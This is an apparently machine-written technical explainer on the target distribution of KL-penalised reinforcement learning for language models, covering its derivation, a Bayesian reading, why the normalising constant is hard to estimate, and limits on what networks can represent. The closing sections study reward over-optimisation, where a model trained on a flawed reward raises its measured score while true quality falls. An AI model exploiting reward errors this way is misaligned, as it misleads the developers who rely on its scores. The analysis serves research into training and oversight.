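# Approximating the target distribution when language models are fine-tuned with reinforcement learning

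## The distribution that KL-penalised training aims at

A language model is a probability distribution over text. It treats text as a sequence of tokens (words or fragments of words) and, at each position, gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Multiplying these probabilities along a text gives the probability of the whole text, so a model that predicts one token at a time still defines a distribution over complete texts. Developers first fit this distribution to a very large body of writing, much of it from the internet. Korbak (2024) argues in *Aligning language models with human preferences* that this is not enough, because such writing contains insults, falsehoods and private details, and a model that imitates it well reproduces them.

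Developers therefore train the model further, often with reinforcement learning. The model receives a prompt x and produces a complete output y, called a rollout. A reward function gives the pair a number r(x,y), and training changes the model's parameters to make high-reward rollouts more likely. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare outputs, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which output people prefer. The reward model's score is the reward. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the output, for instance by running tests on code, and typically returns 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) uses the same objective for both, since only the source of r differs.

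Many of these training methods also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. The reward and the penalty together determine one ideal distribution over outputs for each prompt. The formula for this distribution is short, but nobody can evaluate it exactly for a real language model, and training can only approximate it.

### The objective and its exact optimum

The penalty needs a measure of how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL:

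KL(p‖q) = Σ p(y) log [p(y)/q(y)]

The sum runs over all outputs y, and with natural logarithms the unit is the nat. If a model always gives one answer, and the starting model gave that answer one time in twenty, its KL divergence from the starting model is log 20, or about 3 nats. KL is never negative, which follows from the inequality log t ≤ t − 1 with t = q(y)/p(y), and it is zero only when the two distributions are the same. It is also asymmetric, because KL(p‖q) averages over outputs drawn from p while KL(q‖p) averages over outputs drawn from q, and the two can differ greatly.

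Write π for the model in training and π_ref for the reference model, meaning the model as it stood before the fine-tuning in question. For each prompt the objective is

J(π) = E[r(x,y)] − β KL(π‖π_ref)

where the expectation E is over rollouts from π. The penalty strength β works as an exchange rate, because one nat of drift costs β units of reward. A small β lets the reward move the model further. (Some papers write η for 1/β.)

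Finding the best π takes no calculus. Put the definition of KL into the objective and collect everything under one average:

J(π) = E[r(x,y) − β log π(y|x) + β log π_ref(y|x)]

J(π) = −β E[log ( π(y|x) / (π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β)) )]

This already looks like a KL divergence, except that the lower part of the fraction, π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β), does not sum to one over outputs. Call its sum Z(x), the normalising constant, and divide by it to get a proper distribution, the target:

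π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) exp(r(x,y)/β) / Z(x)

Replacing the lower part of the fraction by Z(x) π*(y|x) pulls a constant out of the average and leaves

J(π) = β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π*)

The first term does not depend on π. The second is at most zero, and is zero only when π equals π*. So the target π* is the unique optimum, and the objective's maximum is β log Z(x). Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, reaches the same result using only the facts that KL is non-negative and is zero only for identical distributions.

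The identity also implies that a model π falls short of the maximum objective by exactly β KL(π‖π*), whatever the reason it differs from the target π*. Real networks cannot represent every distribution, so the best model a network can attain is the one with the smallest KL(π‖π*). This quantity is called the reverse KL, and KL(π*‖π) is called the forward KL. Both appear later as training losses.

Adding the same constant to every reward for a prompt leaves the target distribution unchanged, because the constant cancels against Z. Z also cancels from the odds between two outputs, which are their odds under the reference model times exp(Δr/β), where Δr is the difference between their rewards. An output with zero probability under the reference model also has zero probability under the target, however large its reward.

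The formula is older than language models. Dymetman traces it to work on control theory by Kappen (2005) and Todorov (2007), and says the fine-tuning literature largely rediscovered it. Ziegler and colleagues mention the optimum in an early paper on learning from human feedback (2019) but don't derive it. Korbak, Elsahar and colleagues point this out in *On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) and supply a proof through the reverse KL. The algorithms that developers run usually optimise stand-ins for J, so π* is the optimum of the stated objective but only approximately the distribution that a given training run aims at.

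### Four possible answers

To illustrate the formula, suppose that β = 0.25 and the model can give only four answers to a particular prompt. A is a common wrong answer, B is half right, and C and D are correct but rare.

| Answer | Reference probability | Reward | exp(r/β) | Reference probability × exp(r/β) | Target probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.70 | 0 | 1.00 | 0.700 | 0.133 |
| B | 0.25 | 0.5 | 7.39 | 1.847 | 0.350 |
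| C | 0.04 | 1 | 54.60 | 2.184 | 0.414 |
| D | 0.01 | 1 | 54.60 | 0.546 | 0.103 |

The fifth column sums to Z = 5.277, and dividing each entry by Z gives the last column. Expected reward rises from 0.175 under the reference model to 0.692 under the target. The target has KL(π*‖π_ref) = 1.106 nats, so its penalty is 0.25 × 1.106 = 0.276. Subtracting the penalty from the expected reward leaves 0.416, which equals β log Z, as expected from the identity. The reference model has no penalty, so its net value is its expected reward, 0.175. This is 0.241 below the optimum, and the gap equals 0.25 times the model's reverse KL to the target, 0.963 nats.

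Training that reaches the optimum still leaves the wrong answer A with 13% of the probability, because at this β, removing that 13% would increase the KL penalty by more than it would increase the expected reward. C and D have equal rewards, so they keep the 4-to-1 odds that the reference model gave them.

A model that always answers C earns the full reward of 1, but its KL divergence from the original model is log 25, or 3.22 nats, so its net value is 0.195, barely better than no training at all. Its reverse KL to the target is only 0.88 nats, but its forward KL is infinite because the target gives A, B and D some probability and this model gives them none. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains more generally that forward KL penalises a model wherever the target has probability and the model lacks it.

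### What happens without the penalty

If β is zero, the objective is expected reward alone. In the example, every mixture of C and D then earns the maximum of 1, so all are equally optimal. If C scored even slightly higher than D, the only optimum would be to answer C every time.

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, call this distribution collapse and argue that it follows from the objective itself. They say it would occur even with perfect exploration and a reward that captured human preferences perfectly, because any probability on a suboptimal output lowers the expected reward. They cite earlier studies of translation, summarisation, dialogue and code generation in which reward maximisation made samples less fluent and less varied.

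A user who wants a translation may only want the best one, not a full distribution. Korbak and colleagues partly concede this objection in a footnote, but note that a full distribution can be used to measure a model's uncertainty and that the single most likely output is often poor. The mathematical claim is hard to dispute as a claim about the optimum, though a short training run may stop well before collapse. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also attributes the pressure towards collapse to the expected-reward objective, and describes the KL penalty as a counterweight that needs careful tuning.

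Korbak and colleagues credit the penalty with preserving the fluency and diversity of the original model. But GX-Chen et al. (2026), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning for Generative Modelling Is Designed to Mode Collapse*, argue that in common settings, such as a weak penalty combined with equal verifiable rewards, the target itself concentrates its probability, and no choice of optimisation algorithm can repair that. In the four-answer example, D is as good as C, yet no value of β raises D above a quarter of C's probability. If C were ten thousand times as likely as D under the reference model, it would be ten thousand times as likely under the target too. The penalty preserves whatever variety the reference model had among equally good answers but cannot create more. When β is small, it also gives little protection to answers whose rewards are only slightly lower.

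### The Bayesian reading

Korbak and colleagues interpret the target as the result of a Bayesian update. Bayes' rule multiplies a prior, what one believed beforehand, by the likelihood of the evidence, then normalises. The target has the same form, with π_ref as the prior and exp(r/β) as the likelihood. On this view, fine-tuning updates the reference model on the information that its outputs should be good.

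Their derivation introduces a yes-or-no variable O, standing for "this output is optimal", and sets the probability of O = 1 given y to exp(r(x,y)/β). (They work with β = 1; the general case is the same.) A probability cannot exceed one, so the rewards must be zero or negative. This is harmless, because subtracting the largest reward from all of them leaves the target unchanged. Bayes' rule then gives the distribution of outputs conditional on O = 1, and it is π*. The overall probability of O = 1 is Z, and for any model π,

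log Z(x) ≥ E[r(x,y)]/β − KL(π‖π_ref)

The right-hand side is J(π)/β. Statisticians call such a bound an evidence lower bound. Raising it by adjusting a model's parameters is variational inference, which brings the model as close as it can get, in reverse KL, to a posterior that is too difficult to work with directly. KL-penalised reinforcement learning is therefore variational inference. Physicists describe the same mathematics as minimising a free energy.

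The new vocabulary is most useful because it separates deciding which distribution a developer wants, which Korbak and colleagues call modelling, from approximating that distribution, which they call inference. A model can be bad because its target does not express what people want or because it approximates a good target poorly, and fixing one problem does not fix the other. The separation also groups training with methods that leave the network's parameters unchanged, such as drawing many outputs and discarding the unacceptable ones, since these can also approximate a posterior.

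The paper also suggests that reinforcement learning is the wrong framework for fine-tuning language models. It argues that success depends on minimising a divergence to a target distribution, because reward maximisation without one degenerates, while methods that minimise one without reinforcement learning work well. This argument is weaker than the mathematics behind it, since the identity can be read in either direction and maximising a reward minus a drift penalty has exactly the same optimum. The term exp(r/β), which the Bayesian view treats as evidence, is also not something observed, and a developer decides how strongly it counts by choosing β. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* more carefully calls it a pseudo-likelihood. Korbak and colleagues admit that the Bayesian view gives little help in choosing such settings. They add that it does not explain the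 2022 finding by Bai and colleagues that expected reward grows during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL from the starting model.

### Pass-or-fail rewards and conditioning on success

With a reward of 0 or 1 the Bayesian reading becomes nearly literal. Let P be the probability that the reference model passes the check on a given prompt. Every passing output has weight exp(1/β) and every failing output has weight 1, so

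Z = 1 − P + P exp(1/β)

and the target's probability of passing is P exp(1/β)/Z, a formula that Shu, Wei and colleagues (2026) also give in *Reference-Sampled Boltzmann Projection for KL-Regularized RLVR*. Suppose that a checker passes C and D in the example and fails A and B. Then P = 0.05, and the target passes 12.5% of the time at β = 1, 74% at β = 0.25 and 99.9% at β = 0.1.

For small β, the second part of Z is much larger than the first. Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) show in *GIST* that the target then multiplies the reference probability of each correct output by about 1/P and that of each wrong output by about exp(−1/β)/P. As β approaches zero, the second factor vanishes, and the target becomes π_ref(y|x)/P for correct outputs and zero for the others. This is the reference model conditioned on success, the distribution one would get by sampling from it repeatedly and keeping only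 the correct outputs. In the example, it gives C 80% and D 20%.

A developer can also define such a target from the start. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a dialogue system that must never curse. The developer sets the probability of every output containing a curse to zero and renormalises the rest, which keeps their original proportions.

The equivalence with conditioning holds only in the limit as β approaches 0. Shu and colleagues illustrate the difference with a prompt that has two possible outputs, each with reference probability one half, of which one passes. Training on the passing output alone produces a model that always passes. The target gives the passing output probability exp(1/β)/(1 + exp(1/β)), which is 73% at β = 1, and the always-passing model scores 0.31 lower than the target on the penalised objective. At β = 0.25 the probability rises to 98% and the gap in the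 objective shrinks to less than 0.005. If the reference model never succeeds on a prompt, there is no success to condition on. Every possible output then has reward 0, so Z equals 1 and the target is the reference model.

### A fixed target or a sequence of targets

So far π_ref has stood still. Some training methods instead reset the reference to the latest version of the model every so often, and penalise drift from there. Each round then has its own target, which reweights the current model by exp(r/β), and the theory of optimisation calls such an update a mirror descent step. If every round hits its target exactly, the sequence is easy to follow, with ∝ meaning "equal up to a normalising constant":

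π₁ ∝ π_ref exp(r/β)

π₂ ∝ π₁ exp(r/β) ∝ π_ref exp(2r/β)

πₖ ∝ π_ref exp(kr/β)

Since kr/β equals r/(β/k), k exact steps with strength β give the same distribution as one exact step with strength β/k. If β varies between steps, 1/β for the equivalent single step is the sum of 1/β over all the steps.

A second round in the four-answer example takes the probabilities to 0.004, 0.084, 0.730 and 0.182, which is the fixed target for β = 0.125. Expected reward rises to 0.954, and the distance from the original model grows from 1.106 to 2.54 nats, although each round's penalty measured only the distance from the previous round's model. With resets, the target therefore depends on the number of rounds as much as on β, and a run that continued indefinitely would end up with only the highest-reward outputs, in their original proportions.

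Resetting the reference has the same optimum as taking one step with a smaller β, but makes that optimum easier to reach. In *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) show that with a fixed reference, getting within a small amount ε of the best possible reward requires β to be of the order of ε, and a penalty that weak barely restrains the model during training. They construct a problem on which the starting model finds a best answer in at most six tries on average, but plain gradient ascent drives the probability of that answer almost to zero while expected reward keeps rising. Recovery then takes a number of steps exponential in 1/√ε, even with exact gradients. With resets, β can stay moderate because the small improvements accumulate. For exact steps, the shortfall in reward after k rounds is at most (β/k) log C, where C is the average number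 of tries the starting model needs to find a best answer.

The constructed problem is a worst case, and Huang and colleagues expect, but do not prove, that large language models face the same difficulty. Their guarantee for resets also requires high accuracy in each round. The permitted error, measured in KL, shrinks slightly faster than the inverse square of the number of rounds, because errors compound when each target builds on the previous model.

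The two schemes can also be combined. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (2024) penalises drift from the original reference model and from the previous round's model at once. With a fixed reward and a step size η, the update in the present notation is

πₖ₊₁ ∝ π_ref^(βη) πₖ^(1−βη) exp(ηr)

where ^ marks a power. Setting πₖ₊₁ equal to πₖ and solving gives π_ref exp(r/β) up to normalisation, the original fixed target. Whether a series of updates sharpens without end or settles at π* therefore depends on whether a penalty towards the original model stays in the objective.

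## Why the exact distribution cannot be computed

For any single output, the numerator of the target's formula is easy to evaluate. One pass of the reference model over the text gives π_ref(y|x), and the reward function gives r(x,y). Z(x) is infeasible to compute because it sums the same quantity over every output the model could produce. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 texts of exactly 100 tokens, and real outputs are often thousands of tokens long.

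*Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) points out that Z is usually called intractable because of this enormous sum. The sum is one of four difficulties, and probably the least serious. The second is that generating text from the target requires a next-token probability at every position, and each one depends on an average over all possible continuations. Third, a sample of outputs gives a bad estimate of Z when high rewards are rare. Fourth, a network of a given size may have no parameter setting that reproduces the target. These difficulties can occur separately. For example, a developer could know Z exactly and still have no practical way to sample from π*.

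### A sum over rewards instead of outputs

Matrenok and colleagues group the outputs by reward. All outputs with reward r carry the same factor exp(r/β), so only their combined probability matters:

Z(x) = Σ P_ref(r|x) exp(r/β)

The sum runs over reward values, and P_ref(r|x) is the probability that an output from the reference model receives reward r. This expression is the moment generating function of the reward distribution, evaluated at 1/β. Two prompts with different answers have the same Z if the reference model's rewards follow the same distribution on both.

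The earlier formula for pass-or-fail rewards, Z = 1 − P + P exp(1/β), is the simplest case. Its only unknown is the success rate P, so the number of possible texts, 10^500, does not appear in it. The difficulty of estimating Z by sampling depends on how unevenly exp(r/β) varies between outputs rather than on how many outputs there are, just as a pollster needs no larger sample in a country of a billion people than in one of ten million.

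Conversely, someone who knew Z for a suitable range of β could recover the full reward distribution. Matrenok and colleagues conclude that no general formula for Z can exist while the reward distribution is arbitrary. Their training method therefore replaces each reward with its rank among the reference model's rewards, because the distribution of ranks is known. This replacement also changes the target distribution.

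### Next-token probabilities

Knowing Z gives the exact target probability of any finished output, but a language model has to produce its output from left to right. Let s be the text written so far, and let W(s) be the average of exp(r/β) over the reference model's ways of finishing it. The target's probability for the next token a is then

π*(a|x,s) = π_ref(a|x,s) × W(sa) / W(s)

where sa means s followed by a. Before the first token, W equals Z. At every later position both averages are new. Lin, Jaech and colleagues (2021), in *Limitations of Autoregressive Models and Their Alternatives*, write the same probability as a ratio of two sums over all texts with a given beginning. (The quantity β log W(s) is the soft value of s, which methods for steering generation try to estimate.)

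In the four-answer example, suppose that A and C start with one token and B and D with another. The reference model gives the token that starts A and C a probability of 0.74. The average of exp(r/β) is 3.90 after that token and 9.20 after the other, and Z is 5.277. The target probability of the token that starts A and C is therefore 0.74 × 3.90 / 5.277, or 0.547. This is lower than 0.74, even though C is the most probable answer under the target, because most texts that begin with that token end as A. A model can match the target's probabilities for the first token only if its parameters already reflect the rewards of the answers that tend to follow each option.

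### Sixteen rollouts and a rare success

Since Z is an average over the reference model's outputs, the obvious way to estimate it is to sample n outputs and average their factors:

Ẑ = (1/n) Σ exp(r(x,yᵢ)/β)

This estimate is unbiased, meaning that its average over many repetitions is Z, but a single estimate can be far off. For example, suppose we estimate Z from 16 rollouts with β = 0.1, on a prompt where the reference model succeeds 1% of the time. The true Z is 221, so β log Z is 0.54.

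| Successes among 16 rollouts | Probability | Estimate of β log Z |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 85.1% | 0 |
| 1 | 13.8% | 0.72 |
| 2 or more | 1.1% | 0.79 or more |

No batch comes near the right answer. The average of the last column over many batches is only 0.11, because the logarithm of an unbiased estimate is too low on average.

These errors distort the target. The true target multiplies the probability of each correct output by about 100 and divides that of each wrong one by 221. If all sixteen samples fail, the estimated target is identical to the reference model. If one succeeds, the estimated target multiplies the probability of each correct output by 16 and divides that of each wrong one by 1,378, as if the model succeeded far more often than it does.

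More rollouts help. About 300 give a 95% chance of at least one success, and once successes appear, getting Z wrong by a factor of two changes β log Z by only 0.07. For rewards that take fewer than ten values, Matrenok and colleagues suggest simple counting, which they call much easier and more reliable than estimating a continuous distribution. This is reasonable if the developer can run several times 1/P rollouts per prompt.

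Missing a rare success when sampling from the reference model matters little if the target also rarely succeeds. With P = 10^−6 and β = 0.1, Z is 1.02, so the target barely differs from the reference model and an estimate of 0 for β log Z is nearly correct. Halving β to 0.05 raises Z to 486. The target then succeeds 99.8% of the time, but the reference model still takes a million rollouts on average to produce one success. The estimate is therefore badly wrong when P is well below 1/n and well above exp(−1/β).

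If all sixteen samples in a batch fail, they have the same factor, so their sample variance is zero and the estimate looks perfectly certain even when it is wrong. Chatterjee and Diaconis (2015) prove in *The sample size required in importance sampling* that this problem is general. For any tolerance, there is a sample size, the same for every problem, by which the estimated variance will very probably have fallen below that tolerance, however far the estimate is from the truth. The sample size in their proof is impractically large, but they also plot a simple example in which the estimated error stays fairly small throughout a million samples, which is misleading.

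They suggest instead averaging the largest factor's share of the total over many batches, and trusting the estimate once this average falls below a threshold such as 0.01. For P = 0.01 and 16 rollouts, the average share is 0.20, so the test correctly rejects the estimate. But they also construct a case in which the test fails, and it fails in the same way when successes are rare. With P = 10^−6, β = 0.05 and batches of 1,000, the average share is 0.002, which passes the test, although nearly every batch gives an estimate of 0 for β log Z when the true value is 0.31.

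### Rewards with a long tail

Reward models give scores on a continuous scale, and there the cost can be far worse. Suppose that the reference model's rewards follow a standard normal distribution, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Reweighting by exp(r/β) changes the exponent of the density to

−r²/2 + r/β = −(r − 1/β)²/2 + 1/(2β²)

If the reference model's rewards are normal with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the target's rewards are also normal with standard deviation 1, but their mean is 1/β, and the normalizing constant Z is exp(1/(2β²)). At β = 0.1, the target's mean reward is ten standard deviations above the reference model's, and β log Z is 5. Half of Z comes from rewards above 10, which occur about once in 10^23 rollouts from the reference model. The best reward in a million rollouts is usually a little under 5, and an estimate from those rollouts would put β log Z at roughly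 3.5 instead of 5.

Matrenok and colleagues say that a reasonable estimate needs about 10^40 samples per prompt. Chatterjee and Diaconis's rule gives far fewer, about exp(KL(π*‖π_ref)). The KL in this example is 50 nats, so that is e^50, or about 5 × 10^21.

The two figures come from different criteria. Write ρ for the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x), which equals exp(r/β)/Z. The sampling estimate divided by the true value, Ẑ/Z, is the average of ρ over the sample, and it should be close to 1. Its variance is

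Var(Ẑ/Z) = (E[ρ] − 1)/n

with the expectation taken over the target. Requiring a small variance means that n must exceed E[ρ], which for normal rewards with standard deviation σ is exp(σ²/β²). For σ = 1 and β = 0.1 this is e^100, which is nearer 10^43 than the published 10^40.

The KL rule averages log ρ before exponentiating, which, as *Beyond exponential tilting* (2026) notes, dampens the influence of rare, large weights. By Jensen's inequality, it never gives a higher figure than the variance criterion, and the gap can be arbitrarily large. *Importance Sampling and Necessary Sample Size* (2016) points to cases where the variance is infinite and e^KL is still the relevant number.

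Here the variance criterion overstates how many samples are needed to estimate Z. Most of the variance comes from rewards near 20, which contribute almost nothing to Z and would almost certainly not appear even in e^100 samples.

The e^KL figure marks a threshold on a logarithmic scale, and the threshold is sharp only when log ρ stays close to its average under the target. In this example log ρ has a standard deviation of 10, so the required number of rollouts could easily differ from e^50 by a factor of e^10 or more. Chatterjee and Diaconis's lower bound implies that an estimate from e^30 rollouts, about 10^13, has at most a 32% chance of reaching half of the true Z. Rewards below 11 contribute 84% of Z, and a reward above 11 appears about once in 5 × 10^27 rollouts. The practical requirement lies somewhere between the two published criteria, and even the lower one is infeasible.

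For the pass-or-fail prompt with P = 0.01 the criteria hardly differ. The KL rule gives 95 samples and the variance criterion 99, both close to 1/P. The disagreement comes from the tail, and for normal rewards it depends only on the ratio σ/β:

| σ/β | e^KL | Variance criterion |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.6 | 2.7 |
| 3 | 90 | 8,100 |
| 5 | 270,000 | 7 × 10^10 |
| 10 | 5 × 10^21 | 3 × 10^43 |

Matrenok and colleagues say that the rewards in their experiments have a right tail. That is a much weaker claim than saying the rewards follow a normal curve for ten standard deviations, which nobody could check by sampling because finding a single reward that far out would take 10^23 rollouts. Their claim that any distribution with an infinite right tail behaves as badly as a normal distribution or worse is too strong. For example, a distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can have a density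 that falls like exp(−cr⁴) for a suitable constant c. At β = 0.1, its target lies only 2.8 standard deviations out, the KL is about 8 nats, and e^KL is around 3,000.

If rewards have a fixed range, the number of samples needed has an upper limit for any given β. For rewards between 0 and 1, ρ cannot exceed exp(1/β), so at β = 0.1 even the variance criterion never requires more than about 22,000 samples for a relative error of order one. The choice of σ = 1 is also somewhat arbitrary. In Matrenok and colleagues' chat experiments on one dataset, the average score from their reward model rose from about 0.15 before training to about 0.20 after it, so a standard deviation of 1 seems much too wide for that scale. But developers adjust β to the scale of the reward, and Matrenok and colleagues tried values from 10^−2 down to 10^−6 for one method trained on these raw scores. With β that small, the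 number of samples needed can still be very large even if the scores span a narrow range.

The figure of 10^40 is best read as a property of the normal distribution, but the difficulty remains in less extreme cases. With normal rewards and σ/β = 5, a developer would still need hundreds of thousands of rollouts for each prompt.

### Whether a cleverer algorithm could avoid the cost

Plain averaging is crude, but in one setting even the best algorithm must wait for good outputs to appear among the samples. Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi (2025) prove this in *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* Their result uses the coverage coefficient, which is the largest value of the ratio π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x) over all prompts and outputs. It is roughly the number of samples the reference model needs to produce a near-optimal answer by chance.

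The coverage coefficient is the maximum of the ratio ρ, the variance criterion is its average under the target, and e^KL is the exponential of its average logarithm. In the four-answer example they are 10.3, 5.9 and 3.0. With normally distributed rewards, the coverage coefficient is infinite at every β, so it can make the target look impossible to approximate even where the other two measures are small.

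In Foster and colleagues' setting, an algorithm does not know the reward in advance and has to query it one output at a time. It can sample from the reference model, or from any other model in a given family, but each sample costs one call. The family consists of models of the form

π_θ(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) exp(⟨θ, φ(x,y)⟩/β)

where φ(x,y) is a list of d numerical features of the output, θ is a list of d adjustable weights, and ⟨θ, φ⟩ is the sum of their products. The target belongs to this family by assumption, so a model that represents it exactly is available. The algorithm sees the features of an output only after sampling it.

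With rewards scaled to a range of 1, Foster and colleagues prove that any algorithm that reliably gets near the optimum must either query the reward at least |Y|/8 times, where |Y| is the number of possible outputs, or make at least a constant times

min{exp(β²d/2), exp(1/(2β)), C}

sampling calls, where C is the upper limit that the problem sets on the coverage coefficient.

The proof uses a single prompt with only one good response. The reference model almost never produces this response, and neither does any other model in the family unless its weights θ point in almost exactly the right direction. To find the response, an algorithm can either search the possible weights without guidance, which takes work exponential in d, or sample from the reference model about C times.

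The number of sampling calls made by the SpannerSampling algorithm grows in proportion to the coverage coefficient, multiplied by a polynomial in the other quantities. In this framework, coverage therefore bounds the number of calls from both above and below, and it limits computation rather than data. An earlier algorithm by Xie and colleagues (2024) needs a number of reward queries that doesn't depend on coverage, but each of its updates involves an optimisation problem that nobody knows how to solve efficiently.

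It is less clear how much of this carries over to real training. The theorem describes the worst problem in a class, and the minimum number of calls it implies is modest at ordinary settings. At β = 0.1 the middle term is e^5, so that minimum is at most a constant times 148. It becomes prohibitive only for much smaller β. The construction also has a single prompt, so an algorithm cannot train on easier problems first, whereas developers train on many prompts and hope that skill on some carries over to others. Developers can also inspect the network and compute its features for any text, including a correct answer written by a person.

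Foster and colleagues describe one way around the bound. If a model that generates token by token can represent the target, and the features suit each step as well as the whole output, an algorithm can explore step by step. The computation this takes depends on coverage of single tokens, which can be far better than coverage of complete outputs. For a text of 100 tokens, each half as likely under the reference model as under the target, the ratio of target to reference probability is 2^100 for the whole text but only 2 at each step.

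### Whether a network can hold the target

That workaround assumes a network can compute W(s) with the limited computation it does for each token, but W(s) may be too hard to compute within that limit. Training can do much of the work in advance and store the results in the parameters, but the number of possible beginnings s grows exponentially with their length, and the parameters can hold only a limited amount of information about them.

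Lin and colleagues prove that autoregressive models, which generate one token at a time, sometimes cannot match the target distribution exactly, even if the number of parameters and the time per token can grow as any polynomial in the length of the text. In their example, each text is a logical formula over yes-or-no variables, followed by a list of values for those variables. The text receives a positive weight if the values make the formula true, and zero otherwise.

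Computing the weight of a complete text is easy, since a program only has to check whether the values satisfy the formula. Computing the probability of the first value after the formula is much harder. Lin and colleagues show how to turn any formula into a slightly different one that always has a solution, but has one starting with "yes" only if the original formula can be solved. A model with the correct next-token probabilities would therefore decide in a single step whether the original formula has a solution, which is a famously hard problem. Approximating the probabilities to within a constant factor is just as hard, even with randomness and even if every text has positive weight.

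The proof assumes that NP is not contained in P/poly. Roughly, this means that no collection of programs of polynomial size, one for each input length, can solve every problem whose solutions are quick to check. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it. If it is true, no amount of data or training will let a network compute the exact distribution unless its size grows faster than any polynomial in the length of the text.

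The theorem's hardness result does not apply to KL-penalised targets when β is fixed and rewards lie between 0 and 1. The factors exp(r/β) then all lie between 1 and exp(1/β), so a fixed number of sampled continuations is enough to approximate W(s) however long the text is. The hardness can only appear if β shrinks as texts get longer, or if the target excludes failures altogether. For a formula with 100 variables and one solution, a reference model that guesses the values at random succeeds once in 2^100 attempts, and β has to fall to about 0.014 before the target gives that solution much probability. At that β, the number of continuations needed is also around 2^100, so sampling is impractical.

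Lin and colleagues prove that no autoregressive model of polynomial size can capture certain sets of texts, even though it is easy to check whether a text belongs to them. They say they don't know whether this is true of most easily checked sets. The theorem also doesn't give the text length at which a particular network starts to fail.

The result only partly applies to models that write out their reasoning. Lin and colleagues show that an autoregressive model becomes much more powerful if it can first produce hidden text of polynomial length, which the reader ignores. Hidden text after the answer adds nothing. *Beyond Autoregression* (2024) likewise notes that enough intermediate reasoning steps extend what transformers, the networks behind most language models, can express. However, the probability of an answer then becomes a sum over every piece of reasoning that could have led to it.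 The model can still sample answers easily, but it may no longer be able to compute how likely any one of them was.

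## How reward errors change the distribution being aimed at

In practice, the reward r stands in for something a developer cannot write down or easily measure, such as whether a careful reader would approve of an answer or whether a program really works. The target's formula contains r, not the quality it stands for, so a model that matched the target perfectly would reproduce every mistake in the reward. A better sampler or training method brings the model closer to those mistakes, so it makes sense to check the reward before improving the approximation.

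Suppose answer D in the four-answer example is wrong and deserves a reward of 0, but the reward model scores it 1. At β = 0.25, the target raises D's probability from 1% to 10.3%. With the correct score of 0, the target would give D only 0.2%. The error multiplies D's odds against every other answer by exp(1/0.25), or about 55. The target's average measured reward is still 0.692, but its average true reward is 0.589.

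C and D have equal scores, so D keeps a fifth of their combined probability at any β. If the reward model scores D above C, a smaller β makes the target worse by raising D's share. The next table gives the exact target when D scores 1.2 but should score 0.

| β | Probability of D | Measured reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 1% | 0.18 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 3% | 0.28 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 6% | 0.43 | 0.36 |
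| 0.25 | 20% | 0.77 | 0.52 |
| 0.125 | 53% | 1.08 | 0.45 |
| 0.05 | 93% | 1.19 | 0.07 |

As β decreases, measured reward keeps rising, but true reward peaks at 0.54 near β = 0.2 and then falls below its starting value. These results are for the exact target distributions, so flaws in training do not contribute to the decline.

### Noise in the scores

Errors that are zero on average also shift the target. Let each output's score be s = r + ε, where ε is independent Gaussian noise with mean 0 and standard deviation σ. The output's expected weight, before normalising, is its reference probability times

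E[exp(s/β)] = exp(r/β) × exp(σ²/(2β²))

For σ = 0.2 and β = 0.1, the extra factor is e², or about 7.4. If σ is the same for every output, the factor multiplies all the expected weights equally and cancels. If σ varies between outputs, those with noisier scores gain probability, and equally good outputs with accurate scores lose it.

The gain in weight is very uneven. The median noisy output gains nothing, while one whose score is two standard deviations too high has its weight multiplied by 55. Among many outputs with the same true reward, those sampled from the target distribution have an average error of σ²/β, which is 0.4 here, so their scores overstate their quality by two standard deviations on average.

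Averaging k independent scores before exponentiating reduces the expected factor, because the mean has variance σ²/k. Four scores reduce the factor from 7.4 to 1.65, and sixteen reduce it to 1.13. Exponentiating each score first and then averaging leaves the expected factor at 7.4 for any k, and more scores only give a more precise estimate of the inflated weight.

*A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF* (Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) writes the second procedure as an effective reward, β log E[exp(r/β)], derived from the Bayesian reading by averaging the likelihood exp(r/β) over the uncertainty about r. For Gaussian uncertainty with mean μ, this equals μ + σ²/(2β), so the noisy output receives a bonus of 0.2. But the KL-penalised objective depends on the reward only through its average, so its optimum uses the mean score. Noise that changes every time an output is scored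 therefore does not change the target, though it makes training less efficient. A reward model usually gives the same output the same score each time, so its errors do change the target, and querying it again does not average them out.

### Reward over-optimisation

Over-optimisation occurs when true quality falls while the measured reward keeps rising. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. To avoid paying for human judgements at every step, they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. This model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used 90% of the labels to train smaller reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then trained a language model against a smaller reward model and recorded the scores from both reward models.

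The gold reward rose and then fell. Writing d for the square root of the KL from the initial model, they found that it followed

R(d) = d(a − b log d)

with fitted constants a and b. The peak is where log d = a/b − 1. The constant a was nearly the same for every size of reward model, while b changed smoothly with size, which let them predict the peak. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its peak at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion. Reward models trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance.

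Most of these runs had no KL penalty, so the curve follows a model through training rather than a series of exact targets. In the runs with a penalty, the model stopped earlier on the same curve, but its gold reward at a given distance from the starting model did not change. Gao and colleagues warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings.

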